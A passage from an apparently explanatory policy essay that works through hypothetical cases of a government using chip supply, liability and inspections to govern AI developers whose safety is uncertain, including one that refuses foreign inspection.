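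The government should also try milder measures first. It could show Larkspur the results and ask for a repair, or ask Canada to stop the release. Hendrycks and colleagues prefer liability to licensing as a way to make developers improve their safeguards, and would presume a developer partly responsible when someone misuses its AI to cause great harm. But holding Larkspur liable after an epidemic would do little to repair the harm. If Larkspur will not cooperate, the government could hold back its next delivery of chips for, say, 90 days, have a different team repeat the tests, and resume supply if the model passes.

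People will disagree most about how long to wait. Those who trust the test results will want to act at once, because nobody can recall a virus or published weights. Others have seen laboratory tests exaggerate real dangers and will want the results confirmed before Larkspur loses its customers. A short suspension is a sensible compromise if officials actually let it expire. It would be much harder to defend if an American developer with the same results kept its chips.

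### A careful firm that refuses inspection

Tamarisk, based in a country on poor terms with the United States, publishes good safety research, keeps its weights secret and has never had a serious accident. It refuses to let American inspectors into its data centre because it fears they would steal its methods.

The government has no evidence that Tamarisk is dangerous. It can infer little from Tamarisk's refusal, since both a careful company with valuable secrets and a reckless one with something to hide would refuse. Calling Tamarisk "unsafe" on this basis would be unfair.

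A seller can attach conditions to a sale without distrusting the buyer. Suppliers of nuclear material insist on inspections even when the buyer has a spotless record. The government could offer Tamarisk new chips on condition that someone checks how it uses them, and could let it choose an inspector from a neutral country. Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest that an AI system could examine a developer's code on site and report only whether the developer had kept its commitments, although they call this idea speculative. If Tamarisk turned down every method that protected its secrets, its refusal would start to look like evidence against it.

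How far the government may go depends on who should bear the burden when a developer's safety is uncertain. People who believe the next generation of models could kill millions will say that a developer must show it is safe before it gets the compute to build one, while people who doubt this will say that a company with a clean record should be able to buy what its competitors buy. American developers still control much of what outside reviewers see and publish, so if the US government demanded full access to Tamarisk, it would be asking for more than it gets from developers at home.
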